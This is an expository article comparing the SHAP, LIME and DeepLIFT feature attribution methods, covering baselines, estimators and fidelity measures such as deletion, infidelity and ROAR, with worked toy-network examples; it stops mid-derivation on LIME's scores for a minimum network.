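# Comparing the fidelity of SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT on the same classifiers

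## How SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT score the features behind a prediction

SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT are three widely used feature attribution methods. Each takes a trained machine-learning model and one of its predictions, and assigns every input feature a number for how much it contributed to that prediction. A hospital might use one to find out whether a model predicts flu from a patient's symptoms or from an ID number that happens to correlate with the diagnosis. A geneticist might use one to find the stretches of DNA that a network has learned to recognise. The three methods often return different numbers for the same model and input, so their fidelity matters. Fidelity is how well the attributions reflect what the model computes, whether or not people find them convincing.

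LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the model near one input with a simple linear formula and takes the attributions from that formula (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, *Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) traces a neural network's output back through its layers to the inputs (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, 2017). SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players (Lundberg and Lee, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, 2017). SHAP is a quantity that several algorithms estimate, some of them by reusing parts of LIME or DeepLIFT.

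### Outputs and baselines

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ with $d$ features and returns a score for each class. A feature may be a column in a table, a word in a document or a pixel in an image. In a neural network, the last linear layer produces logits, which can be any real numbers, and a sigmoid or softmax function converts them into probabilities between 0 and 1.

An attribution can divide up the logit or the probability, and the choice changes the scores. Shrikumar and colleagues use the example of a probability $\sigma(x_1 + x_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and both features start from zero, so the probability starts from 0.5. If $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 0$, the probability is almost exactly 1 and $x_1$ gets all of the 0.5 increase. If both features equal 100, each gets 0.25, even though $x_1$ now adds twice as much to the logit. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore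 prefer to attribute the logit. With a softmax, they also subtract each feature's mean contribution over all the classes, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Ribeiro and colleagues defined LIME on the probability. If a comparison applies one method to the logit and another to the probability, it compares explanations of two different functions.

Every attribution also depends on a baseline, or reference, which is the value that stands for a feature being absent. In a linear model $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i$, feature $i$ is credited with $\beta_i (x_i - b_i)$, where $b_i$ is its baseline. Crediting it with $\beta_i x_i$ amounts to choosing a baseline of zero, which can be arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a linear model of height, weight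 and gender applied to a man. Gender contributes nothing to his prediction if men are coded as 0 but contributes −10 if they are coded as 1, although the model and the man are the same in both cases. Using the average of the data as the baseline removes this problem, but it compares him with a person who is half male and half female. In images, a black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero, however much the classifier relies on them, because a feature that equals its baseline gets no credit.

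For nonlinear models, changing the baseline can move credit from one feature to another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where two baselines produce different attributions, each correct for its baseline. The two features share the output equally when the baseline is (0, 0), but $x_2$ gets all the credit when the baseline is (1, 0), because only $x_2$ has changed.

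SHAP and DeepLIFT are built so that the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, the output minus the baseline output, but LIME does not guarantee this. The property is called completeness (Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy, and Shrikumar and colleagues call it summation-to-delta).

A toy network from the DeepLIFT paper illustrates what each method does. It has two inputs, a hidden unit $h = \max(0, 1 - i_1 - i_2)$ and an output $y = 1 - h$. The output rises with $i_1 + i_2$ until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. At the input (1, 1) the network is saturated, meaning that a small change to either input leaves the output at 1. The gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each input, is therefore zero for both. Setting just one input to zero also leaves the output at 1. But setting both to zero reduces it to 0, so together the inputs account for all of the output.

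### LIME

LIME first divides the input into parts that can each be on or off, which Ribeiro and colleagues call interpretable components. Each component is a word in a text or a superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, in an image. LIME turns a superpixel off by greying it out. The input to be explained has every component on. LIME then makes many altered copies, picking at random how many components to keep in each copy and then which ones. Each copy is represented by a string of zeros and ones $z'$, which LIME turns back into a text or image $z$ and feeds to the classifier to get $f(z)$.

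Copies that resemble the original count for more. Their weight is the exponential kernel

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right),$$

where $D$ is a distance (cosine distance for text, Euclidean for images) and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. LIME fits a linear surrogate model $g(z')$, a simple stand-in for the classifier, by making the weighted squared error small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 .$$

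The surrogate may use at most $K$ components, so that a person can read the result. Finding the best set of $K$ components is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues use a shortcut called K-Lasso. The lasso is a regression that penalizes the size of the coefficients, which forces many of them to exactly zero. As the penalty loosens, components enter the regression one after another as their coefficients become nonzero. LIME takes the first $K$, drops the penalty and refits them by ordinary weighted least squares. The fitted coefficients are the attributions, and all other components score zero.

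LIME's scores depend considerably on the kernel width, as the saturated network shows. Suppose the four on/off combinations of its two inputs turn up equally often, and the kernel gives weight 1 to the original, $a$ to a copy with one input off and $a^2$ to the copy with both off. Least squares with an intercept then gives each input a coefficient of $a/(1+a)$. This is about one half for a very wide kernel ($a$ close to 1), one third for $a = 0.5$ and about 0.09 for $a = 0.1$. As the kernel narrows, the coefficients approach zero, the value the gradient gives. The surrogate's output also differs slightly from the network's. At $a = 0.5$, it predicts 1.11 at the input where the network returns 1.

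LIME needs an extra step for tables of numbers, because there is no obvious way to switch off an age or an income. It first cuts each column into bins, by default at the quartiles of a training set supplied by the user. According to *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), LIME then makes each altered copy by drawing a bin at random for every column and drawing a value inside that bin from a truncated normal distribution. The switch for a column is 1 if the new value falls in the same bin as the original and 0 otherwise, a coding that *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) also describes. A coefficient for age therefore compares being in this person's age quartile with being in any of the other quartiles, which serve as the baseline.

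Sampling this way covers the whole range of the data. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that the copies look more like a global sample than a local one, and that only the closeness weights make the fit local. The width is hard to set. If it is very large, one linear formula has to approximate the whole model. Only copies with every switch on carry any weight when the width is very small, and Garreau and von Luxburg point out that the fit then collapses to a constant. The default software also departs from the 2016 recipe by using ridge regression for the final fit, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero.

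Ribeiro and colleagues described two limits of LIME. First, the switches may not be able to express what the model does. For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of superpixels will explain why. Second, if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will fit. They suggested measuring the surrogate's error on the sampled copies and showing it to the user. In 2016, explaining a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest with 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop, and explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took about ten minutes.

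### SHAP and the meaning of a missing feature

Lloyd Shapley's rule of 1953 divides the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Imagine the players joining in a random order. Each is credited with the change in payoff when they join, and the Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. In SHAP the players are features, and the payoff $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Written over sets, the value for feature $i$ is

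$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. In the saturated network, whichever input joins first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each input comes first half the time, so each gets one half. Lundberg and Lee's case for the rule is a uniqueness theorem: among attributions that take the form of a sum over features, only Shapley values satisfy completeness together with two other conditions.

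The formula leaves $v(S)$ open, though, because most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing. There are three common ways round this.

- **Baseline.** Fill the missing features from one fixed reference input. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls the result Baseline Shapley.
- **Marginal.** Fill them from many rows of a background dataset, ignoring the values of the features that are present, and average the outputs. This gives the same answer as computing baseline Shapley values for each background row and averaging those.
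- **Conditional.** Average only over values that are plausible given the features that are present.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. They simplified it to the marginal version by assuming that the features are independent. They also gave an optional second assumption, that the model is linear, which allows a single average input to replace the whole background. KernelSHAP, the usual estimator for arbitrary models, uses the marginal version by default.

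Marginal and conditional Shapley values can differ on whether a feature the model does not use gets any credit. Chen, Covert and colleagues cite a mortality model that did not take body mass index as an input. Conditional values still gave the index high importance, because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. Marginal values give no credit to unused features, which makes them suitable for debugging. However, computing them involves running the model on unlikely combinations, such as one person's weight with another's body mass index, where its behaviour may be erratic. Conditional values are much harder to compute, because they require averages over people who match on a feature, and exact matches can be rare. An average over people who are exactly 5.879 feet tall, for example, may rest on one person.

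The choice of background data can also greatly change the scores. In *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019), Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained the predicted mortality of a 67-year-old man. His age and sex drove the prediction when he was compared with the general population, but neither mattered when he was compared with men over 60.

### Estimating SHAP values by querying the model

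Computing Shapley values exactly takes $2^d$ evaluations of $v$. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features, and beyond that one has to estimate them.

Shapley value sampling follows the definition most closely. To score feature $j$, the algorithm shuffles the features, takes the set $S$ of features before $j$, and records $v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)$. The average over $M$ shuffles is an unbiased estimate whose variance is proportional to $1/M$. Each feature needs its own sampling run, so the method is slow when there are many features.

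KernelSHAP scores all the features at once. Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME's regression on switches would return exact Shapley values if one removed the penalty on complexity and changed the weights. The weight for a set of switches $z'$, of which $|z'|$ are on, has to be

$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)} .$$

KernelSHAP's weighting is very different from LIME's, in which weights only fall as more components are turned off. With ten features, KernelSHAP gives a combination with one feature on a weight of 0.1, the same as a combination with nine on, while one with five on gets about 0.0014. The rationale is that a feature's effect shows most clearly when it appears almost alone or when it alone is missing. The weight is infinite when no features or all features are on, so KernelSHAP handles these two cases as constraints. The intercept must equal the baseline output,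 and the attributions must sum to the difference between the output and that baseline, which guarantees completeness.

The equality with Shapley values holds when the regression covers every combination. In practice KernelSHAP samples combinations, so its results vary from run to run. It usually draws them with probability proportional to the formula above (*Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, 2023). Later work has reduced the variation by pairing each sampled set with its complement, so that every feature is present exactly half the time, and by sampling without replacement. According to *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), sampling with replacement can stay inaccurate for small $d$ even after $2^d$ draws, which is enough evaluations to compute the exact answer. Two studies that both report "KernelSHAP" may therefore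 have used estimators of rather different quality.

For tree ensembles such as random forests, a separate algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact Shapley values in polynomial time.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT records the activation of every unit in the network on two inputs, the real one and a reference input that the user picks. For a unit $t$, the difference from reference is $\Delta t = t - t^0$, where $t^0$ is its activation on the reference input. DeepLIFT then splits the output's difference among the input differences $\Delta x_i$, so that the contributions $C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}$ add up to $\Delta t$.

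The bookkeeping runs on multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution per unit of difference:

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x} .$$

It resembles a derivative, except that it covers the whole step from the reference to the input instead of an infinitesimal one. Multipliers also obey a chain rule. If inputs $x_i$ feed hidden units $h_k$, which feed an output $y$, then

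$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y} = \sum_k m_{\Delta h_k \Delta y} \times m_{\Delta x_i \Delta h_k} .$$

Once each layer has its multipliers, a single backward pass combines them, much as backpropagation combines derivatives. Multiplying the result by $\Delta x_i$ gives the attribution of input $i$.

DeepLIFT's multipliers depend on the kind of layer. Under the Linear rule, a weighted sum $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$ uses its weights as multipliers, so input $i$ contributes $w_i \Delta x_i$. The constant $b$ cancels because it is the same for the input and the reference. A nonlinear unit with one input, such as a ReLU (which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones unchanged), can follow the Rescale rule, which sets the multiplier to $\Delta y / \Delta x$. This ratio becomes unstable when $\Delta x$ is close to zero, so DeepLIFT uses the gradient there instead.

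On the saturated network with a reference of (0, 0), the sum inside the hidden unit, $1 - i_1 - i_2$, falls from 1 at the reference to −1 at the input, while the unit's output falls from 1 to 0. The Rescale rule divides the change in output by the change in the sum, $-1 / -2$, which gives the unit a multiplier of 0.5, whereas its gradient is zero. The links on either side each have a multiplier of −1, so each input scores $(-1) \times 0.5 \times (-1) = 0.5$. These scores match the Shapley values and sum to 1, the change in the network's output.

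Finite differences also avoid jumps. For a unit that outputs $\max(0, x - 10)$, multiplying the gradient by the input, another common way of scoring features, gives a score that jumps from 0 just below $x = 10$ to a little over 10 just above it, although the output barely changes. With a reference of zero, the Rescale contribution equals the output, so it increases without a jump.

Rescale can still give misleading scores when positive and negative effects cancel inside a unit. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a network that computes $\min(i_1, i_2)$ as $i_1 - \max(0, i_1 - i_2)$. With input (5, 3) and reference (0, 0), the output is 3. The ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1. The first input contributes 5 directly and −5 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, and the second input gets all 3. But the minimum depends on both inputs, since setting either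 one to zero would make the output zero.

The RevealCancel rule deals with this by keeping the positive part $\Delta x^+$ and the negative part $\Delta x^-$ of a unit's input difference apart. It credits the positive part with its average effect when it arrives first and when it arrives second:

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^- + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\big],$$

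where $f$ is here the unit's own function, and treats the negative part the same way. This is a Shapley value for a game with two players. In the example the positive part is 5 and the negative part −3, which gives $\Delta y^+ = 3.5$ and $\Delta y^- = -1.5$. Both inputs now come out at 1.5, and so do the exact Shapley values. RevealCancel costs more to compute, and it can pass credit back to noise. If a unit did not fire because its input was only noise, Rescale sends nothing back, while RevealCancel may find an effect by looking at the positive part alone.

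The user chooses DeepLIFT's reference input, and Shrikumar and colleagues advise asking what one wants to measure differences against. For handwritten digits they used an all-black image, the natural background. For DNA they used the background frequencies of the four letters, or averaged the scores over many shuffled versions of the sequence. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, Koenen and Wright (2023) describe software that defaults to a reference of zero and the Rescale rule. They also warn about max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each patch, because that value is often in a different place for the input than for the reference. Their package can treat the layer as an average in the backward pass.

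### Estimating SHAP values from inside a network

DeepSHAP uses DeepLIFT's backward pass to estimate SHAP values. It computes Shapley values for small components of the network, where this is easy, and chains them together with multipliers. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee used the average input as the single reference. In 2019, Chen, Lundberg and Lee replaced it with a set of background inputs, running the backward pass once for each and averaging the attributions, and proved that this kind of average is the right one for SHAP values. In their test on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, DeepSHAP with 1,000 random baselines avoided the low scores that DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gave to dark regions of images.

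Each backward pass that DeepSHAP averages is still approximate. With the Rescale rule, DeepSHAP handles the nonlinear unit correctly but then passes its value back linearly, as if the unit and the weighted sum feeding it could be explained separately. Chen, Covert and colleagues therefore class both DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP as free of variance but biased when judged as estimates of Shapley values. Rerunning either method with the same references gives the same numbers, and more computation does not reduce the error. The noise in Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP shrinks as the sample grows.

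GradientSHAP goes back to gradients but takes them at many points. It rests on a method called expected gradients, which *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) writes as

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \mathcal{B},\; t \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - b_i)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{t x + (1-t) b}\right].$$

The algorithm draws a baseline $b$ from the background distribution $\mathcal{B}$ and picks a random point on the straight line between $b$ and $x$. It multiplies the gradient at that point by $x_i - b_i$ and averages the result over many draws. Some implementations also add Gaussian noise to the input, as in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026). With a single baseline and no noise, the algorithm estimates integrated gradients, an older method. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*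 (2019) shows that the attributions sum to the output minus the average output over the baselines. With a finite number of draws, this equality is only approximate. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out that with a wide background distribution, the attributions explain the gap from an average output rather than the gap between two particular runs.

Sampling along the line solves the saturation problem. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the toy network has a gradient of 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so each input again gets one half. In the minimum network, the second input is always the smaller on the line from (0, 0) to (5, 3), so the gradient for the first is always zero. GradientSHAP therefore gives the inputs 0 and 3, however many samples it takes, as does DeepSHAP with the Rescale rule. The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and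 1.5. LIME, with closeness measured by the number of switches off and $a = 0.5$ as before, gives 2 and 2. Reporting only that "SHAP" was used omits which variant was used, and that can change the result even for a network with two inputs.

### Where all three can run

LIME, Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP need only a model's outputs, so they work on any classifier. DeepLIFT needs the weights and activations of every layer, and a rule for each type of layer, so it cannot explain a random forest, which has no layers. All three methods can therefore be compared on the same model only if it is a neural network. Results on tree ensembles can be used to compare only SHAP and LIME.

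Even on neural networks, the methods need very different amounts of computation. KernelSHAP queries the model once for every pairing of a sampled feature combination with a background input, so 2,000 combinations and 100 background inputs require 200,000 queries. DeepLIFT needs one backward pass. On images, users often keep the computation for LIME and KernelSHAP manageable by scoring superpixels, which are patches of pixels. DeepLIFT scores single pixels, so comparing the methods requires adding up its scores within each patch.

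| Method | What it needs | Main settings | Cost of one explanation | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Model queries | Components, number of samples, kernel width, $K$ | One query per sample, plus a regression | Any |
| Shapley value sampling | Model queries, baseline or background data | Number of orders, background | Two evaluations of $v$ per feature for each sampled order | Any |
| KernelSHAP | Model queries, baseline or background data | Number of combinations, sampling scheme, background | Combinations times background inputs, plus a regression | Any |
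| DeepLIFT | Weights and activations of every layer | Reference, Rescale or RevealCancel, logit or probability | Forward passes for the input and the reference, one backward pass | Neural networks |
| DeepSHAP | Weights and activations of every layer, background data | Background, rule for nonlinear units | One DeepLIFT run per background input | Neural networks |
| GradientSHAP | Gradients, background data | Background, number of samples, added noise | One gradient per sample | Differentiable models, mainly neural networks |

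## What fidelity means and how a comparison would measure it

An attribution has high fidelity if it correctly identifies what the model relied on, even if it looks wrong to a person. If an image classifier recognises ships by the water around them, a heatmap centred on the ship would match what most people expect but misdescribe the classifier. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) calls an explanation plausible if people agree with it and faithful if it picks out what the model relied on. The benchmark contains seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Overlap with human markings therefore measures plausibility. Sarpong and Commey point out that an attribution can match a human-drawn box perfectly while the model uses something outside the box.

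The difference matters in lending, for example. US creditors that turn down an applicant must state their principal reasons, which must describe factors they actually considered or scored. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that a creditor could otherwise give an innocuous reason for a denial that was based on a protected characteristic.

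Stability is a separate property: whether similar inputs get similar attributions. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, measure it as the largest distance between the attribution for $x$ and the attribution for any nearby data point with the same prediction. An attribution with the same numbers for every input gets the best possible score, an optimum that Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) call vacuous in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. They also show that moderate averaging of an attribution over nearby inputs can improve both fidelity and stability.

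Simplicity concerns how few features carry the credit. Bhatt and colleagues measure its opposite, complexity, as an entropy:

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|},$$

where $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$. Giving all the credit to one feature makes the complexity 0, and sharing it equally among $d$ features makes it $\ln d$. If a model uses all its inputs about equally, a faithful attribution has to be complex.

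### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Fidelity scores from separate papers cannot be compared directly, because they depend on much more than the attribution method, including the dataset. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports an insertion test (defined below, higher is better) on 100 images from each of several datasets. DeepLIFT averaged 0.976 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 0.28 on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. LIME averaged 0.807 on MNIST and 0.34 on ImageNet. Comparing DeepLIFT's ImageNet score with LIME's MNIST score would put LIME far ahead, although DeepLIFT did better on MNIST.

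The names of the measures are also unreliable. Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024), who present *BEExAI*, a software library for benchmarking attributions on tabular data, note that the literature gives the same measure several names and several formulas. Some papers even use "completeness" to mean fidelity.

A fair comparison runs every method on the same trained model and the same inputs. Using the same architecture is not enough, because two training runs can produce networks that rely on different features, and two different attributions could then both be right. The methods also have to explain the same output, whether a logit or a probability, and at the same scale, because some measures depend on scale. For example, doubling the output and all the attributions quadruples the squared error.

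Attribution methods use a baseline, and so do most fidelity tests, because they remove features and need values to replace them. Sithakoul and colleagues list several options for the replacement: zero, the mean, the median, random draws, an example with a different label and the most distant example in the data. They used zero in their benchmark and wrote that the effect of this choice needs more research. A test that sets features to zero suits a method with a zero baseline. SHAP with a background dataset instead explains the difference between the model's output and its average output over that dataset, so it can score worse on such a test even when it has made no error.

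The comparison must also use the same feature groups for every method. An evaluator who sums DeepLIFT's pixel scores within each LIME superpixel has to do so before taking absolute values, so that positive and negative scores can cancel.

The query budget is harder to equalise. In *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021) gave LIME and KernelSHAP 5,000 samples each for fairness, but acknowledged that the two numbers count different things. With 100 background inputs, KernelSHAP would still query the model 100 times as often as LIME. DeepLIFT with a single reference cannot use a larger budget. It helps to rerun the sampling methods with many more samples and report how far their scores move. Sarpong and Commey suggest doing this after checking the output, grouping and baseline, and before concluding that two methods really disagree.

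The drawback of matching the settings is that most people run the software with its defaults. A comparison of defaults is useful to someone choosing a package, but it cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of, say, its default baseline.

Any table of results should also include random attributions and, for images, an edge detector. Random attributions show what score a method can get without any information about the model. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), another benchmark for tabular data, includes them, and Sithakoul and colleagues draw their random scores from the same range as the scores of the method they are checking. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) adds an edge detector, which produces neat outlines without using the classifier.

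The other row is a simple method such as single-feature removal, also called occlusion. It scores each feature by $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$, the drop in output when the evaluator replaces only that feature with its baseline. This takes $d + 1$ queries. If SHAP uses thousands of queries and does no better, there is little reason to use it, at least for what the test measures.

### Known features and surrogate fit

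Shanklin and colleagues observe that an attribution can be read as a prediction of how much the output will change, as a ranking of the features, or as a selection of the most important ones. Each fidelity measure tests one of these readings. In the formulas below, $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring features, $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input with the features in $S$ at their baseline, and $x_S$ is the input with only those features kept.

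If the evaluator knows which set of features $T$ the model uses, the obvious measure is recall:

$$\text{recall}_k = \frac{|S_k \cap T|}{|T|}.$$

Recall is higher when more of the right features are in the top $k$. Random scores get an average recall of $k/d$, where $d$ is the number of features, so a recall of 0.5 is no better than chance if $k$ is half of $d$. Agarwal and colleagues use stricter versions that also require each feature to have the right rank, the right sign or both.

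The known answer must describe how the model uses the features. Agarwal and colleagues describe a dataset whose labels depend only on features A and B, with C and D closely correlated with them. A model trained on it may use C and D and still be accurate. An attribution that correctly assigns importance to C and D would then fail a test based on how the labels were made. The known answer must also be the same quantity that the attribution method estimates. In a linear model, the coefficients and the contributions $\beta_i(x_i - b_i)$ can rank the features differently, and SHAP estimates the contributions.

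Surrogate fit asks how well the linear formula behind an attribution imitates the model near the input. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) scores it as the share of nearby points where the two outputs are about equal:

$$\text{fit} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|f(z_j) - g(z_j)| < \epsilon\,\big],$$

where $g$ is the surrogate, $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the sampled points and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance that the user sets. LIME comes with a surrogate. For SHAP, Amparore and colleagues build one by dividing each score by the feature's distance from its baseline, which gives a slope.

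Amparore and colleagues tried this on a random forest that predicted caffeine use from ten features, keeping the top four features of each explanation. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how well the surrogate's labels matched the forest's on nearby points. On one case LIME scored 0.762 and SHAP 0.375, but they warn that this measure is biased towards LIME, which fits its surrogate to such points. When they compared the outputs at the input itself, SHAP scored 0.949 and LIME 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match. That comparison is biased towards SHAP, because completeness guarantees it a perfect match when all the features are kept.

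### Measures that use the ranking

A deletion test removes features from the highest-scoring down and records the output after each step. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and adds features in the same order. *RISE* (2018) proposed summarising each curve by the area under it, which is essentially an average over the steps:

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} f(x_{\setminus S_k}), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} f(x_{S_k}).$$

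Here $f$ is usually the probability of the predicted class. A good ranking makes $f$ fall quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion, so low deletion scores and high insertion scores are better. Some studies instead report the area over the perturbation curve, which averages the drop $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S_k})$, so higher values are better.

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the features, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same result as scores of 0.51 and 0.49. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours heatmaps that pick out a small region sharply, insertion favours more spread-out ones, and the size of the image patches affects both results. The evaluator also has to choose whether to rank features by signed score or by absolute value. A feature that counts strongly against the predicted class comes last in a signed ranking but near the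 top in an absolute one.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply the same idea to a fixed set of top features. In the form that DeYoung and colleagues use for text,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S_k}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_{S_k}).$$

High comprehensiveness means the prediction depended on the top words. Confusingly, low sufficiency is the good result, because it means the top words alone nearly reproduce the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues also average each measure over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words. Agarwal and colleagues add noise to the features instead of removing them, and measure the absolute change in probability. They call this change the prediction gap on important features (higher is better) or on unimportant features (lower is better).

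For some models, these measures can't distinguish good rankings from bad ones when $k$ is small. Suppose a spam filter flags any message that contains either of two words, and a message contains both. Removing one word changes nothing, so comprehensiveness at $k = 1$ is zero for every ranking. If the filter instead requires both words, keeping only one never triggers it, so every ranking gets the worst possible sufficiency at $k = 1$.

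### Measures that use the size of the scores

Faithfulness correlation tests whether features with larger total scores produce larger changes in the output. Bhatt and colleagues define it as

$$\operatorname{corr}_{|S| = n}\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\Big),$$

the Pearson correlation over sets of $n$ features. There are usually too many sets to try them all, so they sample some, which makes the result an estimate. Because it is a correlation, multiplying all the scores by ten leaves it unchanged. So does adding the same amount to every score, since all the sets are the same size. An attribution can therefore get a perfect 1 and be badly wrong about the size of every effect.

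Infidelity does penalise errors of size. Yeh and colleagues define it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big],$$

where $I$ is a random change subtracted from the input. The attribution predicts a change of $I^\top\phi$ in the output, and infidelity is the mean squared error of that prediction, so lower is better. Written like this, $\phi$ has to be a rate per unit of input, as a gradient is. SHAP and DeepLIFT scores are already in units of output, so for them the perturbation should be a string of ones and zeros marking which features to remove:

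$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i - [f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})]\Big)^2\Big].$$

The evaluator chooses how often the test removes each set $S$ of features, and Yeh and colleagues proved that this choice determines which attribution has the lowest infidelity. If the test removes one feature at a time, single-feature removal is optimal. If it draws sets with the weights that KernelSHAP uses in its regression, Shapley values are optimal. If it always removes all the features at once, any attribution that satisfies completeness is optimal, however it divides the total among the features.

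### Retraining without the top features

All the removal tests above give the model inputs unlike any in its training data. Hooker and colleagues measured the effect of this on ResNet-50, an image network that scored 76.68% on ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on images altered in this way reached 63.53%, so most of the fall came from the images being unfamiliar to the original network, and much less from lost information.

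In their alternative, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), the evaluator computes an attribution for every training and test image and replaces the top $t$ percent of pixels with the average colour. The evaluator then trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Hooker and colleagues did this for $t$ = 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, with five training runs for each value. Lower accuracy indicates a better attribution, provided that the accuracy is also lower than when the replaced pixels are chosen at random. A variant called KAR (Keep And Retrain) keeps only the top pixels, so higher accuracy is better.

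The retrained network in ROAR is not the one that the attributions explained. According to *GANMEX* (2020), ROAR is more a test of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset than of whether it explains the original network. ROAR also misses redundant features, since the retrained network can learn to use whichever copy remains. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that ROAR scores can improve when heatmaps are processed in ways that add no information about the model.

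### One small model, several winners

These measures can disagree even on a well-behaved model. Shanklin and colleagues constructed one with four on/off features whose output never falls when a feature is switched on. It returns 20 with all four on. Switching off the first feature alone costs 12, more than any other single feature, yet the first two features by themselves produce an output of only 1. They compared three attributions:

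| Scores for the four features | Infidelity, single removals (low is better) | Sufficiency, top two (low is better) | Comprehensiveness, top two (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each measure picks a different winner.

The same thing happens with SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT on a model with two inputs. One example is the earlier minimum network, $f(a, b) = a - \max(0, a - b)$, at $a = 3$ and $b = 2$ with a baseline of zero. The output is 2, and removing $a$, $b$ or both reduces it to 0.

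SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. The first feature added contributes 0 and the second contributes 2, so the scores are (1, 1).

DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule again gives all the credit to the smaller input. Feature $a$ contributes 3 directly and −3 through the hidden unit, so the scores are (0, 2). The RevealCancel rule gives (1, 1), the same as SHAP.

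For LIME, suppose as before that the four on/off combinations turn up equally often, with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 for zero, one and two features removed. The two features play the same role, so they get the same coefficient $c$. With an intercept $c_0$, LIME minimises

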